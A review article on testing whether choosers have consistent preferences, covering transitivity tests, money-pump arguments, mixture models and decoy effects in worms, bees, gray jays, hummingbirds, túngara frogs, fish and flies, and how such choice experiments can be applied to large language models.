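# Testing AI systems for consistent preferences with choice experiments from animal research

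## What the axioms say and how choice experiments test them

In a choice experiment, researchers offer a subject two or more options, record which one it takes, and repeat the offer until a pattern emerges. Economists and psychologists developed the method for people. Biologists have used it for decades on bees, birds and monkeys, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the AI systems that read and write text. They mainly use it to check consistency, meaning whether a subject's separate choices fit one ranking of the options. Economists call choices that pass "rational", though the word suggests more than the tests show. Bateson (2010), in *Rational Choice Behavior*, distinguishes the rationality of a process (flexible, goal-directed use of information) from the rationality of an outcome (choices that agree with one another). The consistency tests concern only outcomes, so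 a simple reflex can pass them and a clever animal can fail.

One way to violate the axioms is to have a preference cycle, which means preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues, 2019) reports such cycles in roundworms. The team placed 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish, put a different attractive chemical at each of two edges, and counted where the worms went. At certain doses, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, yet preferred diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can produce a cycle even when each member ranks the options consistently, as sometimes happens with voters, so the team retested the few worms that had gone to trimethylthiazole in a first trial. These worms also preferred diacetyl in the second. The cause seems to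 be sensory. A moderate background of diacetyl made trimethylthiazole repel the worms instead of attracting them, while a background of trimethylthiazole didn't change their attraction to diacetyl. Only about 3% of the 243 triples of different substances that the team could classify with confidence produced cycles.

The other way to fail involves a decoy, an added option that is worse than one original option in every respect but not worse than the other in every respect. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) discusses an experiment in which rufous hummingbirds chose between a flower with 15 microlitres of 40% sugar solution and a flower with 45 microlitres at 30%. The decoy was a third flower with 10 microlitres at 35%, which was worse than the first flower in both volume and sweetness but sweeter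 than the second. When the decoy was present, the birds chose it about a fifth of the time, and their preference for the 45-microlitre flower over the 15-microlitre one grew stronger. Researchers disagree about whether the birds were inconsistent or merely hungrier.

### Preference, ranking and utility

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains choice. Choice experiments use a simpler sense, common in economics, in which preferring A to B means being disposed to choose A when both are available. A worm can have preferences in this sense, but we can't infer from them whether it experiences anything.

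Preferences are transitive if a chooser that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They are complete if, for any two options, the chooser ranks one at least as high as the other. If preferences are defined by behaviour, completeness is almost guaranteed by a forced choice, a trial in which the chooser must pick one of the options offered, because even a chooser with no view about the options produces an answer. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the preference between two options not depend on which other options are on offer.

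Economists care about completeness and transitivity because, when the options are finite in number, a chooser's preferences have both properties exactly when some utility function represents them. A utility function gives each option a number so that the chooser always ranks an option with a higher number above one with a lower number. One way to construct it is to assign each option the number of options, itself included, that the chooser ranks no higher than it. If the chooser prefers A to B, then by transitivity every option that counts towards B's number also counts towards A's. A itself counts only towards A's number, so A's number is larger. Three options ranked in the order A, B, C get 3, 2 and 1. If the chooser instead prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can represent the preferences, because A's number would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's.

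These numbers show only the order of the chooser's preferences, so 100, 2 and 1 would do as well as 3, 2 and 1. To learn how much more a chooser wants A than B, an experimenter needs further evidence, such as choices between lotteries. A high utility also does not mean that an option is good for the chooser. *CurmElo* (2021), a paper on ranking things by forced choice, treats utility purely as a representation of preferences, which is the safest reading for both worms and language models. Budget tests, which vary prices, are another way to look for a utility function.

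### The money pump

The classic objection to cyclic preferences is that they cost money. Suppose a chooser prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with A. It will swap A for C and then C for B, because it prefers the new item each time. It also prefers A to B by some margin, so it will pay a small fee to swap B for A. It now has A again but has lost the fee, and a trader can repeat the swaps.

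The main objection is that a chooser may foresee the trades and refuse them. If it knows the whole schedule, it can reason backwards from the last offer, where it would pay to recover A. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave it with A minus the fee, while refusing would leave it with C, which it prefers. So it takes the first swap, refuses the second, and keeps C without paying. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) answers this objection by moving the fee to the first offer. The trader begins by letting the chooser pay to keep A for good. If it declines, it may swap A for B, and if it declines that too, it may swap A for C. At the last step it would take C over A, so at the second step it is in effect choosing between B and C, and it would take B. Because it foresees this, it treats the first offer as a choice between B and A minus the fee, and it pays.

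The money-pump argument is about what a chooser ought to prefer, so a biologist can measure preference cycles without accepting it. The argument matters in practice for AI systems that act on a user's behalf. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) lists exposure to Dutch-booking, the betting counterpart of the money pump, among the risks of unstable preferences.

### Choosers that vary

So far we have assumed that a chooser gives the same answer every time, but real choosers don't. A starling that pecks the red key on most trials will peck the green one on some, and an experimenter who counted every such switch as an inconsistency would judge every real chooser inconsistent. The usual remedy, which *CurmElo* credits to the economists Block and Marschak, is to say that a chooser prefers A to B if it chooses A at least half the time. Transitivity must then be restated in terms of probabilities, which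 can be done in several ways.

If a subject chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, weak stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C at least half the time. Under the same conditions, strong stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C at least as often as it chooses A over B or B over C, whichever is more frequent.

Suppose a subject chooses A over B in 70% of trials, B over C in 65%, and A over C in 60%. It passes the weak test, because 60% is above one half, but fails the strong test, which requires at least 70%. The choices still fit the ranking A, B, C, but they conflict with the independent-noise model of why choices vary. In that model, the chooser has one fixed set of option values, and independent random noise affects each choice. The value gap between A and C is therefore the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B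 and C. If the noise is of the same kind throughout, this wider gap should produce the most lopsided choice, but in the example it produces the most even one.

Monkeys can meet the stricter standard. *Smarter than humans* (Schultz, Stauffer and colleagues, 2021) reviews an experiment in which a monkey preferred a large drop of juice to a small drop, and the small drop to a small piece of banana. The monkey chose the large drop over the banana more reliably than it made either of the other two choices.

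A chooser can fail even the weak test without ever having held a cyclic preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show that a mixture model, which draws each choice from one of several complete transitive rankings, can fail it. Sampling error also complicates the test. The psychologist Amos Tversky's influential 1969 experiment on people presented each pair of gambles 20 times. With that many trials, the standard error of the observed difference between true choice rates of 70% and 60% is about 15 percentage points, larger than the difference itself. With 400 trials per pair, it falls to a little over three points, and the failure in the example would show.

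### Adding an option

Independence also needs a probabilistic form, and again the forms differ in strictness. The constant-ratio rule requires the odds of choosing A over B to stay the same when a third option is added. Regularity requires only that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one.

Suppose a subject chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%, and a new option C then takes 10% of choices. Under the constant-ratio rule, A and B should share the remaining 90% in the same proportion as before, giving 54:36:10 for A, B and C. A result of 50:40:10 breaks this rule because the odds of A over B fall from 1.5 to 1.25. It does not break regularity, because neither A's nor B's share has risen. A result of 45:45:10 breaks both, because B's share rises from 40% to 45% after C is added.

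| Choices of A, B and C after C joins a 60:40 pair | Constant-ratio rule | Regularity |
|---|---|---|
| 54:36:10 | holds | holds |
| 50:40:10 | broken | holds |
| 45:45:10 | broken | broken |

Any subject that obeys the constant-ratio rule also obeys regularity, because A then keeps its old share of a total that C has reduced. But a subject can obey regularity and break the constant-ratio rule without changing how it values A or B. If C resembles A, for example, it may take its 10% entirely from trials that would have gone to A, which can produce 50:40:10. Regularity is harder to break without such a change. Even a subject that used a new ranking on every trial would obey it, because any ranking that places B above both A and C also places B above A. A reliable violation of regularity is therefore much stronger evidence that the menu itself has changed the values.

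The axioms apply only if the chooser and the options stay the same between trials. Schuck-Paim and colleagues imagine a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. This doesn't count as a cycle, because the diner's appetite changed between choices. Options can change too. A guest may take a mango from a full basket but leave the last one because taking it would be rude. But one could explain away any inconsistency by describing an option differently from one choice to the next, so experimenters have to decide in advance which differences count.

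### How animals take the test

An experimenter can tell a person how much each option gives and how soon, but an animal has to learn this by trying the options. Schuck-Paim and colleagues gave each starling a panel of keys lit in different colours, each delivering a set amount of food after a set delay. Every block of nine trials began with three no-choice trials, in which a single key flashed and the bird sampled what it delivered. Six choice trials followed in random order: two with all three keys lit, two with only the main pair, and one with each member of that pair against the decoy. The bird's first peck counted as its choice, and the other keys then went dark. Each session had seven blocks, and each treatment had 20 sessions. The analysis used only the last five sessions, when the birds had had time to learn.

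The rest of the design controls for influences on choice other than the food. The computer randomised which side each option appeared on, so that a bird's preference for one side would not be mistaken for a preference for one food. The team also varied which colour went with which option from bird to bird. Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, used similar controls with rhesus macaques. They set two bottles of liquid 13 centimetres apart for 15 minutes, hid the contents under a cloth beforehand, and repeated every test with the bottles switched.

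These precautions are needed because a choice test can fail to measure preference. Pfefferle and colleagues describe a test in which mice chose between almond milk and apple juice at the two ends of a T-shaped maze. Earlier tests had found that these mice strongly preferred almond milk, but in the maze they alternated between the arms and seldom drank anything. Counting arm entries would have suggested that the mice were indifferent, even though they were not choosing between the drinks.

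### From animals to language models

Animal researchers cannot ask their subjects what they prefer. Language models can be asked, but their answers may not be reliable. Schultz and colleagues point out that even a person's statement about what is best for them requires insight and truthfulness. Neither is safe to assume in a system that has learned from human text how people talk about their wishes. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly each model agreed with statements about its own tendencies with how it then behaved in written scenarios. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits, higher self-ratings went with less of the behaviour. Choice experiments are appealing here because they were designed to work without self-reports.

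Researchers disagree, though, about what counts as behaviour in a system whose every output is text. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) treats the general principles a model states as its stated preferences, and its decisions in concrete scenarios as its revealed preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* is stricter and required its 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. This is closer to the starling's situation, in which the bird waits out the delay and eats what it picked. A choice in an imagined scenario has no consequences for the model, so it may be only another kind of statement.

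Choice experiments on language models call for the same caution as those on animals, because an apparent preference or an apparent cycle may come from the test. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its owner. It also describes the opposite case, in which dogs seemed unable to keep track of a hidden object because the container in the test distracted them.

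We know exactly how a language model's choice is computed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that, at each step, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, including the labels of the options, such as "A" and "B". The softmax function divides each score by a setting called the temperature, raises the number e to the result, and divides that by the sum of these values over all tokens. This gives positive probabilities that add up to one. The program then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random with those probabilities.

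If a model chooses between only two labels and their scores differ by one, it picks the higher-scoring label 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) traces the formula to an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959, which is essentially the constant-ratio rule. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) interprets the logits as utilities with random noise added. If the scores were fixed, the odds of choosing A over C would equal the odds of choosing A over B multiplied by the odds of choosing B over C. A model that chose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 65% of the time would therefore choose A over C about 81% of the time, not 60% as in the earlier example.

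Language models are not consistent by construction. The scores are fixed only for a given prompt, and the menu is part of the prompt. If an experimenter adds option C, or replaces B with C, the network recomputes every score, including A's, and the softmax function does not guarantee that the new scores will be consistent with the old ones. The scores also belong to the labels, so a model may favour "A" whatever "A" stands for. This position bias is the counterpart of a bird's preference for one side, and an experimenter can detect it in the same way, by swapping the options.

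## Honeybees and gray jays: preferences that run in a circle

The roundworms' preference cycles seem to come from one smell altering the worm's response to another. Biologists have proposed that cycles in bees and birds come instead from how an animal compares two options when each is better in one respect. Sharoni Shafir's *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994) reports choices by 15 bees between pairs of artificial flowers. The flowers differed in depth and in the volume of sugar water they delivered. Twelve bees' choices fit a single ranking. The other three bees preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A.

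Shafir used the cycles to decide between two accounts of how bees choose. On the absolute account, a bee gives each flower a fixed value and takes the flower with the higher value. On the comparative account, it compares two flowers on depth and volume separately. Only the comparative account allows cycles, but it doesn't require them, so the 12 consistent bees fit both accounts and only the other three are evidence for comparison.

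The evidence from gray jays, which hide hundreds of pieces of food a day for the winter, is more extensive. In autumn 1997 the biologist Thomas Waite gave 12 semi-tame wild jays in Ontario choices between two wire-mesh tubes. Each tube held one of three options: one raisin 28 centimetres in (A), two raisins 42 centimetres in (B), or three raisins 56 centimetres in (C). A jay had to hop into a tube to reach the food, and it presumably felt less safe the further in it went. Regenwetter and colleagues later reanalysed Waite's data.

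Each bird made 50 choices for each pair. Waite swapped the sides after every visit and moved the tubes about 60 metres before starting on a new pair. He used each of the six possible orders of the three pairs with two birds. The jays carried the raisins off to store them, so they had less opportunity than most laboratory animals to fill up during the session.

All 12 jays chose A over B more than half the time, with proportions from 56% to 86% and an average of 71%. All 12 also chose B over C, with proportions from 72% to 100% and an average of 82%. A bird with the fixed ranking A, B, C should find the choice between A and C the easiest. But the jays chose A over C between 32% and 60% of the time, with an average of 48%.

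Every bird therefore failed strong stochastic transitivity, but only five completed a cycle by choosing C over A more often than not. The margin was statistically significant for three of the five when each was tested alone, but for none after correcting for the 12 tests. The jays mostly showed no preference between A and C, where their preference for A should have been strongest.

No jay took A and C in strict alternation, so a fixed position bias did not cause this. Waite swapped the sides after every visit, so a bird that always entered the left tube would have alternated between A and C and scored exactly 50%.

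### Comparing one attribute at a time

Waite's simplest explanation was that a jay takes the safer option unless the other tube holds a lot more food. Suppose that two extra raisins count as a lot more but one doesn't. B holds one more raisin than A, so the jay takes A, which is nearer the entrance. C holds one more than B, so the jay takes B. But C holds two more than A, so the jay takes C. The jay follows the same rule each time, yet its choices form a cycle because two differences that are each too small to matter add up to one that does.

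A jay that traded food against distance at a fixed rate would not make these choices. Going from A to B adds one raisin and 14 centimetres, and so does going from B to C. The bird should therefore take the nearer option in all three pairs or the further option in all three, depending on whether a raisin is worth an extra 14 centimetres.

Psychologists call this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. One attribute decides the choice unless the options differ on another attribute by more than a threshold. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* (Sulis and Khan, 2023) gives an example with four options, the same number as the bees' flowers. An ice-cream eater scores double-fudge chocolate at 100 for taste, double chocolate at 75, chocolate at 50 and pistachio at 25. Each flavour has the same score for the acid reflux it causes. The eater chooses between two flavours by taste unless their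 reflux scores differ by more than 50, in which case the eater takes the one that causes less reflux.

Neighbouring flavours differ by only 25, so the eater chooses by taste, preferring double-fudge to double chocolate, double chocolate to chocolate, and chocolate to pistachio. Double-fudge and pistachio differ by 75, so the eater chooses by reflux and picks pistachio. Sulis and Khan consider this cycle rational because the rule expresses how much discomfort the eater will put up with. The money-pump argument still applies to this eater.

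A cycle doesn't prove that an animal uses such a rule. Waite pointed out that a jay might weigh food, distance and time together in a sophisticated way and still value A less when the alternative is C than when it is B. *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* (2002) reports that decoys can also change the choices of both species, and that finding fits either explanation too. In *(Ir)rationality of Animal Choice?* (2021), a guide to testing transitivity for animal scientists, Regenwetter, Davis-Stober and colleagues complain that different researchers on rationality routinely reject the same null hypothesis and each take the rejection as support for a different theory, even when the theories contradict one another.

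### Pooling animals, and pooling moments

More broadly, the guide concludes that claims that animals are rational or irrational have usually lacked adequate support. One reason is that researchers often pool choices from different animals, and a group's preferences can form a cycle even when no member's do. If one bird ranks three foods A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

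Shafir and Waite avoided this problem by analysing each animal separately. But a single jay's 50 choices are also combined across 50 visits, so the same problem can arise if the bird's preferences change between visits. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with a professor who meets a student three days a week. The student offers her two of three meeting places, and she takes whichever is closer to the room where she has been teaching. On Mondays the places rank A, B, C by closeness, on Wednesdays B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Over many meetings she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, even though on any given day she ranks the places by distance, which can't produce a cycle.

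A jay's wariness could have the same effect as the professor's timetable. At least one of Waite's birds changed its preference during a test, choosing A over C less and less often over the 50 visits.

### An inequality for mixtures of rankings

The professor fits the mixture model, because each of her choices comes from one of three transitive rankings. The model rules out many patterns of choice, no matter how often the chooser's ranking changes. Suppose an animal chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. Under the model, B outranks A on 10% of occasions, and C outranks B on 10%. Together these make up at most 20% of occasions, so the ranking must be A, B, C on at least 80%, and the animal must choose A over C at least that often.

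Write P(AB) for the probability of choosing A over B. The same reasoning shows that P(AC) must be at least P(AB) + P(BC) − 1, or, rearranged:

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1

The inequality has to hold for every way of assigning the labels A, B and C. With three options, relabelling adds only one more limit, on the cycle in the opposite direction. With up to five options, a set of choice probabilities fits the mixture model if and only if every triple of options satisfies the inequality under every labelling.

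This test and weak stochastic transitivity can give opposite results. Suppose a subject chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60%, and A over C 40%. It fails weak stochastic transitivity because 40% is less than half. But it passes this test, since 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 satisfies the inequality, and a mix of four rankings in the right proportions reproduces its choices exactly.

| Ranking | Share of occasions | A over B | B over C | A over C |
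|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | yes | yes | yes |
| B, C, A | 20% | no | yes | no |
| C, A, B | 20% | yes | no | no |
| C, B, A | 20% | no | no | no |
| Resulting proportion | | 60% | 60% | 40% |

A subject might choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90%, and A over C 55%. These choices pass the weak test, which detects only majority cycles, because all three proportions are above half. But 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.55 is 1.25, which exceeds 1, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce them.

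Waite's jays include examples of every combination. Each row below gives the choices of one bird.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 74% | 50% | holds | 0.82, fits a mixture |
| 58% | 74% | 32% | broken | 1.00, just fits |
| 84% | 86% | 60% | holds | 1.10, too high |
| 76% | 80% | 36% | broken | 1.20, too high |

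Even the bird that looks like the clearest case of a cycle could have made exactly the choices it did by switching between three transitive rankings. It chose A over C only 32% of the time, and it is one of the three birds whose preference for C was significant on its own.

### What the reanalysis left

The sum exceeds 1 for eight of the 12 jays, but chance alone would produce some excess. With 50 choices per pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.1, so a value of 1.10 could easily be due to chance. Regenwetter and colleagues also object to the methods of Shafir, Waite and others, who looked for one particular cycle and tested each pair of options separately. Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm, and correcting for the number of tests makes real violations harder to detect.

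The remedy is to test all the inequalities together, which requires special statistics. When a subject's choices break an inequality, the transitive model that best fits them usually lies at the edge of what the inequalities allow, where the standard formulas for significance don't hold.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied such a test to many experiments, and most of the evidence against transitivity disappeared. In Tversky's 1969 experiment, only one of the eight participants violated the mixture model significantly, although Tversky had picked them from 18 people because they seemed prone to cycles. In a new experiment, 18 people each chose within three sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 data sets showed a significant violation, and both came from the same person. They conclude that preferences are generally transitive and that violations turn up about as often as expected from false alarms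 alone.

The jays don't fit that conclusion well. Four of the 12 violated the mixture model significantly. If all 12 had fitted the model, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag four or more birds in only about one experiment in 450. Waite's was also one of only two earlier experiments Regenwetter and colleagues could find that met their standards of reporting each subject separately, using large samples and not selecting subjects. The evidence from the bees is less certain. The reanalyses of individual subjects didn't include them, so the criticisms of Shafir's statistics still stand, but those reanalyses don't show that the three cycles were illusory.

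### Slips, and cycles that cancel out

Breaking the inequality isn't proof of a cyclic preference either. In the mixture model, a chooser can change its mind but never make a mistake. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, shows what happens when mistakes are possible. Suppose a person always ranks the options A, B, C, but slips on 10% of choices between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. The observed proportions are then 90%, 90% and 70%, and the sum is 1.1, which breaks the inequality even though the person's ranking never changes. If the slip rate between A and C were 45%, the proportions would match the 90, 90, 55 example.

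This explanation requires mistakes to be most common between A and C. That is conceivable for a jay, because A and C differ greatly in both food and danger, and a bird may find a large conflict hard to resolve. But it's a poor explanation for a bird that chooses C over A most of the time. If a bird makes mistakes on fewer than half its choices, and equally often in both directions, they only pull the proportions towards 50%. The jay in the last row of the table chose A over B 76% of the time, B over C 80% and C over A 64%. Without mistakes, its proportions would have been even further from 50% and the sum even further above 1. Adding mistakes to the mixture model therefore makes this bird's choices harder to explain.

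Chance could still explain this result, since an excess of 0.2 is only about two standard errors, and so could the layout of the experiment. The mixture model assumes that the animal draws on the same set of rankings throughout, but Waite tested each pair in a separate block of 50 visits. A jay that was nervous during two of the blocks and bold during the block with A and C could have produced these numbers. Waite rotated the order of the blocks, so it's unlikely that all 12 birds drifted in the same direction, but any one bird could have. Regenwetter and colleagues guarded against this better in their own experiment by mixing the pairs together and putting unrelated choices between them.

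Passing both tests also doesn't prove that preferences are transitive. Birnbaum imagines a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A a third of the time, has the opposite cycle another third of the time, and ranks the options A, B, C the rest of the time. This person chooses A over B, B over C and A over C two-thirds of the time each, which satisfies both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture inequality. The person's preferences are cyclic two-thirds of the time, but the two cycles cancel out in the proportion of choices for each pair.

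Birnbaum's solution is to present every pair twice within a short session and to repeat the session many times. He assumes that a person's real preferences don't change within a session, so when two answers to the same question differ, at least one must be a slip. If the slip rate is 10%, the two answers will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Researchers can work backwards from how often the answers differ to estimate the slip rate for each pair, without assuming that it is the same for all pairs or that preferences are transitive. They then look at the complete pattern of answers in each session, because a slip can easily turn a transitive pattern into a cycle once but will seldom produce the same cycle twice in a row.

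With this method, Birnbaum did find cycles. He gave 22 people gambles with three equally likely prizes, such as 15, 15 and 3 for gamble X, 10, 10 and 10 for Y, and 27, 5 and 5 for Z. X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Each person faced every choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven of the 22 showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least some of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their real preferences had changed during the study. An experiment needs to repeat choices within sessions to tell cyclic preferences from changes of mind. Waite tested the jays in long blocks with only one pair in each, so this analysis isn't possible for them.

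### Fish, flies and ants

Many other animals appear to have transitive preferences. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, Dechaume-Moncharmont, Freychet and colleagues (2013) list hens, starlings and a slime mould as examples, with bees and jays as the exceptions. In their own experiment, 40 female cichlids, which are small freshwater fish, chose between a small, a medium and a large male, two at a time. The researchers assumed that a female preferred the male she spent more time beside. Thirty-six of the 40 females had transitive preferences.

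Even females choosing at random would have been transitive 75% of the time, or 30 out of 40, because only two of the eight possible outcomes of three paired choices are cycles. The difference from chance is statistically significant (p = 0.016), but each female chose only once per pair, so the result can't show whether any particular female is consistent. The strength of the preferences is better evidence. Among the transitive females, preferences were stronger between first and third choices than between neighbours in the ranking, a pattern that strong stochastic transitivity requires and the jays did not show.

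The cichlids also seem to use a rule that can't produce cycles. Like the professor, a female seems to rank her options by their distance from a single point. Her favourite tended to be the male closest to 1.3 times her own length, a rule that predicted the favourite in 67% of cases, against 33% for guessing. Because the point depends on her size, pooling the females' choices would have hidden the rule. Most females preferred medium males to small ones and small ones to large ones, but small females leaned towards smaller males and large females towards larger ones.

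The evidence from fruit flies comes entirely from pooled choices. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) offered males females from ten inbred lines, in all 45 possible pairs of lines. Females within a line were genetically identical. Of the possible triples of lines, 95% were transitive, compared with 75% expected by chance. The figure was also 95% in a repeat of the experiment, and 99% with males of an unrelated strain. Males that could not see the females, or could not detect certain chemicals on the females' bodies, still chose transitively.

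But each male chose only once, because mating might have changed his later behaviour, so the result describes the population rather than individual males. Arbuthnott and colleagues argue that individual males probably share the ranking, because the two strains made such similar choices. Some female lines also accepted males more readily than others, and when the researchers corrected for this statistically, the transitive share fell to 88%. They also tested males with decapitated females, which can neither accept nor refuse. In four of five comparisons, males tended to favour the line that had won among live females. Some of the consistency therefore came from the females' behaviour rather than the males' preferences.

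Counting transitive triples is also a crude measure of consistency. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of someone who compares 102 options, numbered 0 to 101, and prefers the higher number in every pair but one. If the exception is preferring 0 to 2, it creates one cyclic triple, but if it is preferring 0 to 101, it creates 100, because each number between 0 and 101 forms a cycle with those two. In both cases, reversing one preference would restore a perfect ranking.

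Ant colonies make some decisions by pooling their workers' choices. When a colony of *Temnothorax albipennis* moves house, its workers settle on one nest between them, so an experimenter can test the consistency of the colony as well as that of a worker. The two may differ, for the same reason that a flock of consistent birds can have cyclic majority preferences. Sulis and Khan found intransitive choices at the colony level in a detailed computer simulation of workers moving nest, but a simulation can't show that living colonies make such choices. If living colonies do, it wouldn't follow that each worker has cyclic preferences. The colony's own cycle still wouldn't be a statistical artefact, because the colony moves to the nest that its workers collectively choose.

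## Decoy experiments in birds, bees, frogs and mammals

A test for cycles compares choices between pairs of options, while a decoy experiment checks whether adding a third option changes the relative preference between the first two. This third option, the decoy, should make no difference. Researchers call the option that is clearly better than the decoy the target, and the other one the competitor. The hummingbird experiment described earlier used this design.

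| Flower | Nectar | Sugar | Compared with the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 15 microlitres | 40% | better in both respects |
| Competitor | 45 microlitres | 30% | more nectar, but less sweet |
| Decoy | 10 microlitres | 35% | |

People offered a decoy tend to shift their choices towards the target, which psychologists call the attraction effect. The earlier similarity hypothesis predicts the opposite, because a new option should take most of its choices from the option it resembles. A shift in either direction violates the constant-ratio rule, but it violates regularity only if the target or the competitor gets a larger share of all choices than it had before the decoy was added.

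### Bees and birds

Shafir and Waite, who had found the cycles in bees and jays, later worked with Brian Smith to test both species with decoys. The bees chose between an artificial flower with a little sugar water that was easy to reach and one with more sugar water that took more effort. Adding a decoy that took the same effort as the first flower but held less sugar water didn't raise the bees' preference for the first flower. Adding one that held as much as the second flower but took twice the effort did raise their preference for the second flower over the first. *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* reports that both species broke the constant-ratio rule by shifting their choices towards the option that resembled the decoy. The jays also broke regularity.

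In *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (Bateson, Healy and Hurly, 2002), the birds' preferences shifted the other way, towards the competitor. The birds fed until they had chosen the target or the competitor at least 150 times on each menu. *Context-dependent foraging decisions in rufous hummingbirds* (2003), by the same team, again varied volume and sweetness, but this time the decoys increased the birds' preference for the flowers that were better than the decoys.

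Adding a decoy can change the odds between two options even if the animal never compares them with it. Suppose a bird takes its favourite flower on 60% of visits and picks at random among the others the rest of the time. With two flowers, the split is 60:40. Adding a decoy as a third flower makes it 60:20:20, so the odds of the favourite over the second flower double from 1.5 to 3. Biologists call this random dilution. It could explain the 2002 hummingbird results, since the birds sometimes took the decoy. Hunger could also explain them, because the decoy was a poor source of energy.

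Dilution could also explain a result in starlings. Bateson (2002) offered them food sources that differed in how much the number of pellets varied. Adding a third source strengthened each bird's preference for its favourite over its second choice, but overall the birds obeyed regularity.

Dilution can't break regularity, because it doesn't make any option more popular. An older hummingbird experiment is therefore more informative, even though its third option was not a strict decoy. When the birds chose between two flowers, they avoided the one with the more variable nectar, but when they chose among three, they preferred the one with intermediate variability. Bateson and colleagues point out that all four birds tested both ways chose the intermediate flower more often with three options than with two, which breaks regularity, although four birds is a very small sample.

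### Frogs choosing between calls

The best-known violation of regularity comes from túngara frogs, whose females choose mates largely by sound. In *Irrational mate choice*, Lea and Ryan (2015) played three artificial male calls and recorded which loudspeaker each female hopped towards. Call A was intermediate in tone and speed, call B repeated quickly, and call C was low but repeated slowly. In one version of the test, all three speakers were on the floor. In the other, call C came from the ceiling, where the female could hear it but not reach it.

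| Females tested | Calls they could hear | Chose B | Chose A | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | B and A | 63% | 37% | not played |
| 90 | A and C | not played | 84% | 16% |
| 90 | B and C | 69% | not played | 31% |
| 40 | all three | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| 79 | all three, with C on the ceiling | 39% | 61% | out of reach |

When the frogs heard two calls at a time, they ranked the calls B, A, C. When C was added to A and B, most of them chose A. The odds of choosing A over B rose from 0.6 to 2 when females could reach C, and to 1.6 when they couldn't. A's share of all choices also rose, from 37% to 55% with C reachable and to 61% with C unreachable, which violates regularity. If each choice is treated as independent, the rise to 55% is only about two standard errors and the rise to 61% is more than three, so the unreachable decoy gives stronger evidence.

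These choices are pooled across females, and pooling can create a cycle even if no single female has cyclic preferences. But pooling can't create this result as long as the same mix of females took each test, because a mixture of rankings obeys regularity whether the rankings belong to one chooser or to many.

C is an unusual decoy, though. Science News' *Decoy switches frogs’ mating call preference* reports that females tend to like low croaks and quick repetition, and C was slow but low. Since A lay between B and C on both attributes, the frogs may have preferred it as the middle option, which is known in people as the compromise effect. Lea told the magazine that the frogs seemed to be hedging. Preferring the middle option would still make the choice depend on which options are available, but the mechanism differs from favouring whichever option beats the decoy.

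The economist Paulo Natenzon accepts the data but denies that the frogs are irrational. In *Comment on “Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs”* (2015), he supposes that each female has one fixed ranking of the calls but hears too little of each call to be sure of its rank. If the ranking is B, A, C, the frogs chose wrongly in 37% of choices between A and B and 31% between B and C, but in only 16% between A and C, although B and C are the furthest apart in value. Natenzon attributes the lower error rate for A and C to their similarity, since people find two similar things easier to compare when the gap in value is the same.

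Now suppose a female can tell that A is better than C and knows nothing else. Of the six possible rankings of three calls, three put A above C:

- B, A, C
- A, B, C
- A, C, B

If all three possibilities are equally likely, A is the best call in two of them, so she should choose A. She will be wrong with these particular calls, but the policy works well over many random trios of males. It works just as well when C is on the ceiling, because she uses C only to learn about A.

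So a violation of regularity can mean that the menu changed what the chooser believed about the options, rather than how much it valued them. Natenzon fitted this account to results already published, so it needs a separate test. If a decoy works by giving the female information about A and B, it should lose its effect once she knows them well, whereas it should keep working if she values each call relative to the others she can hear.

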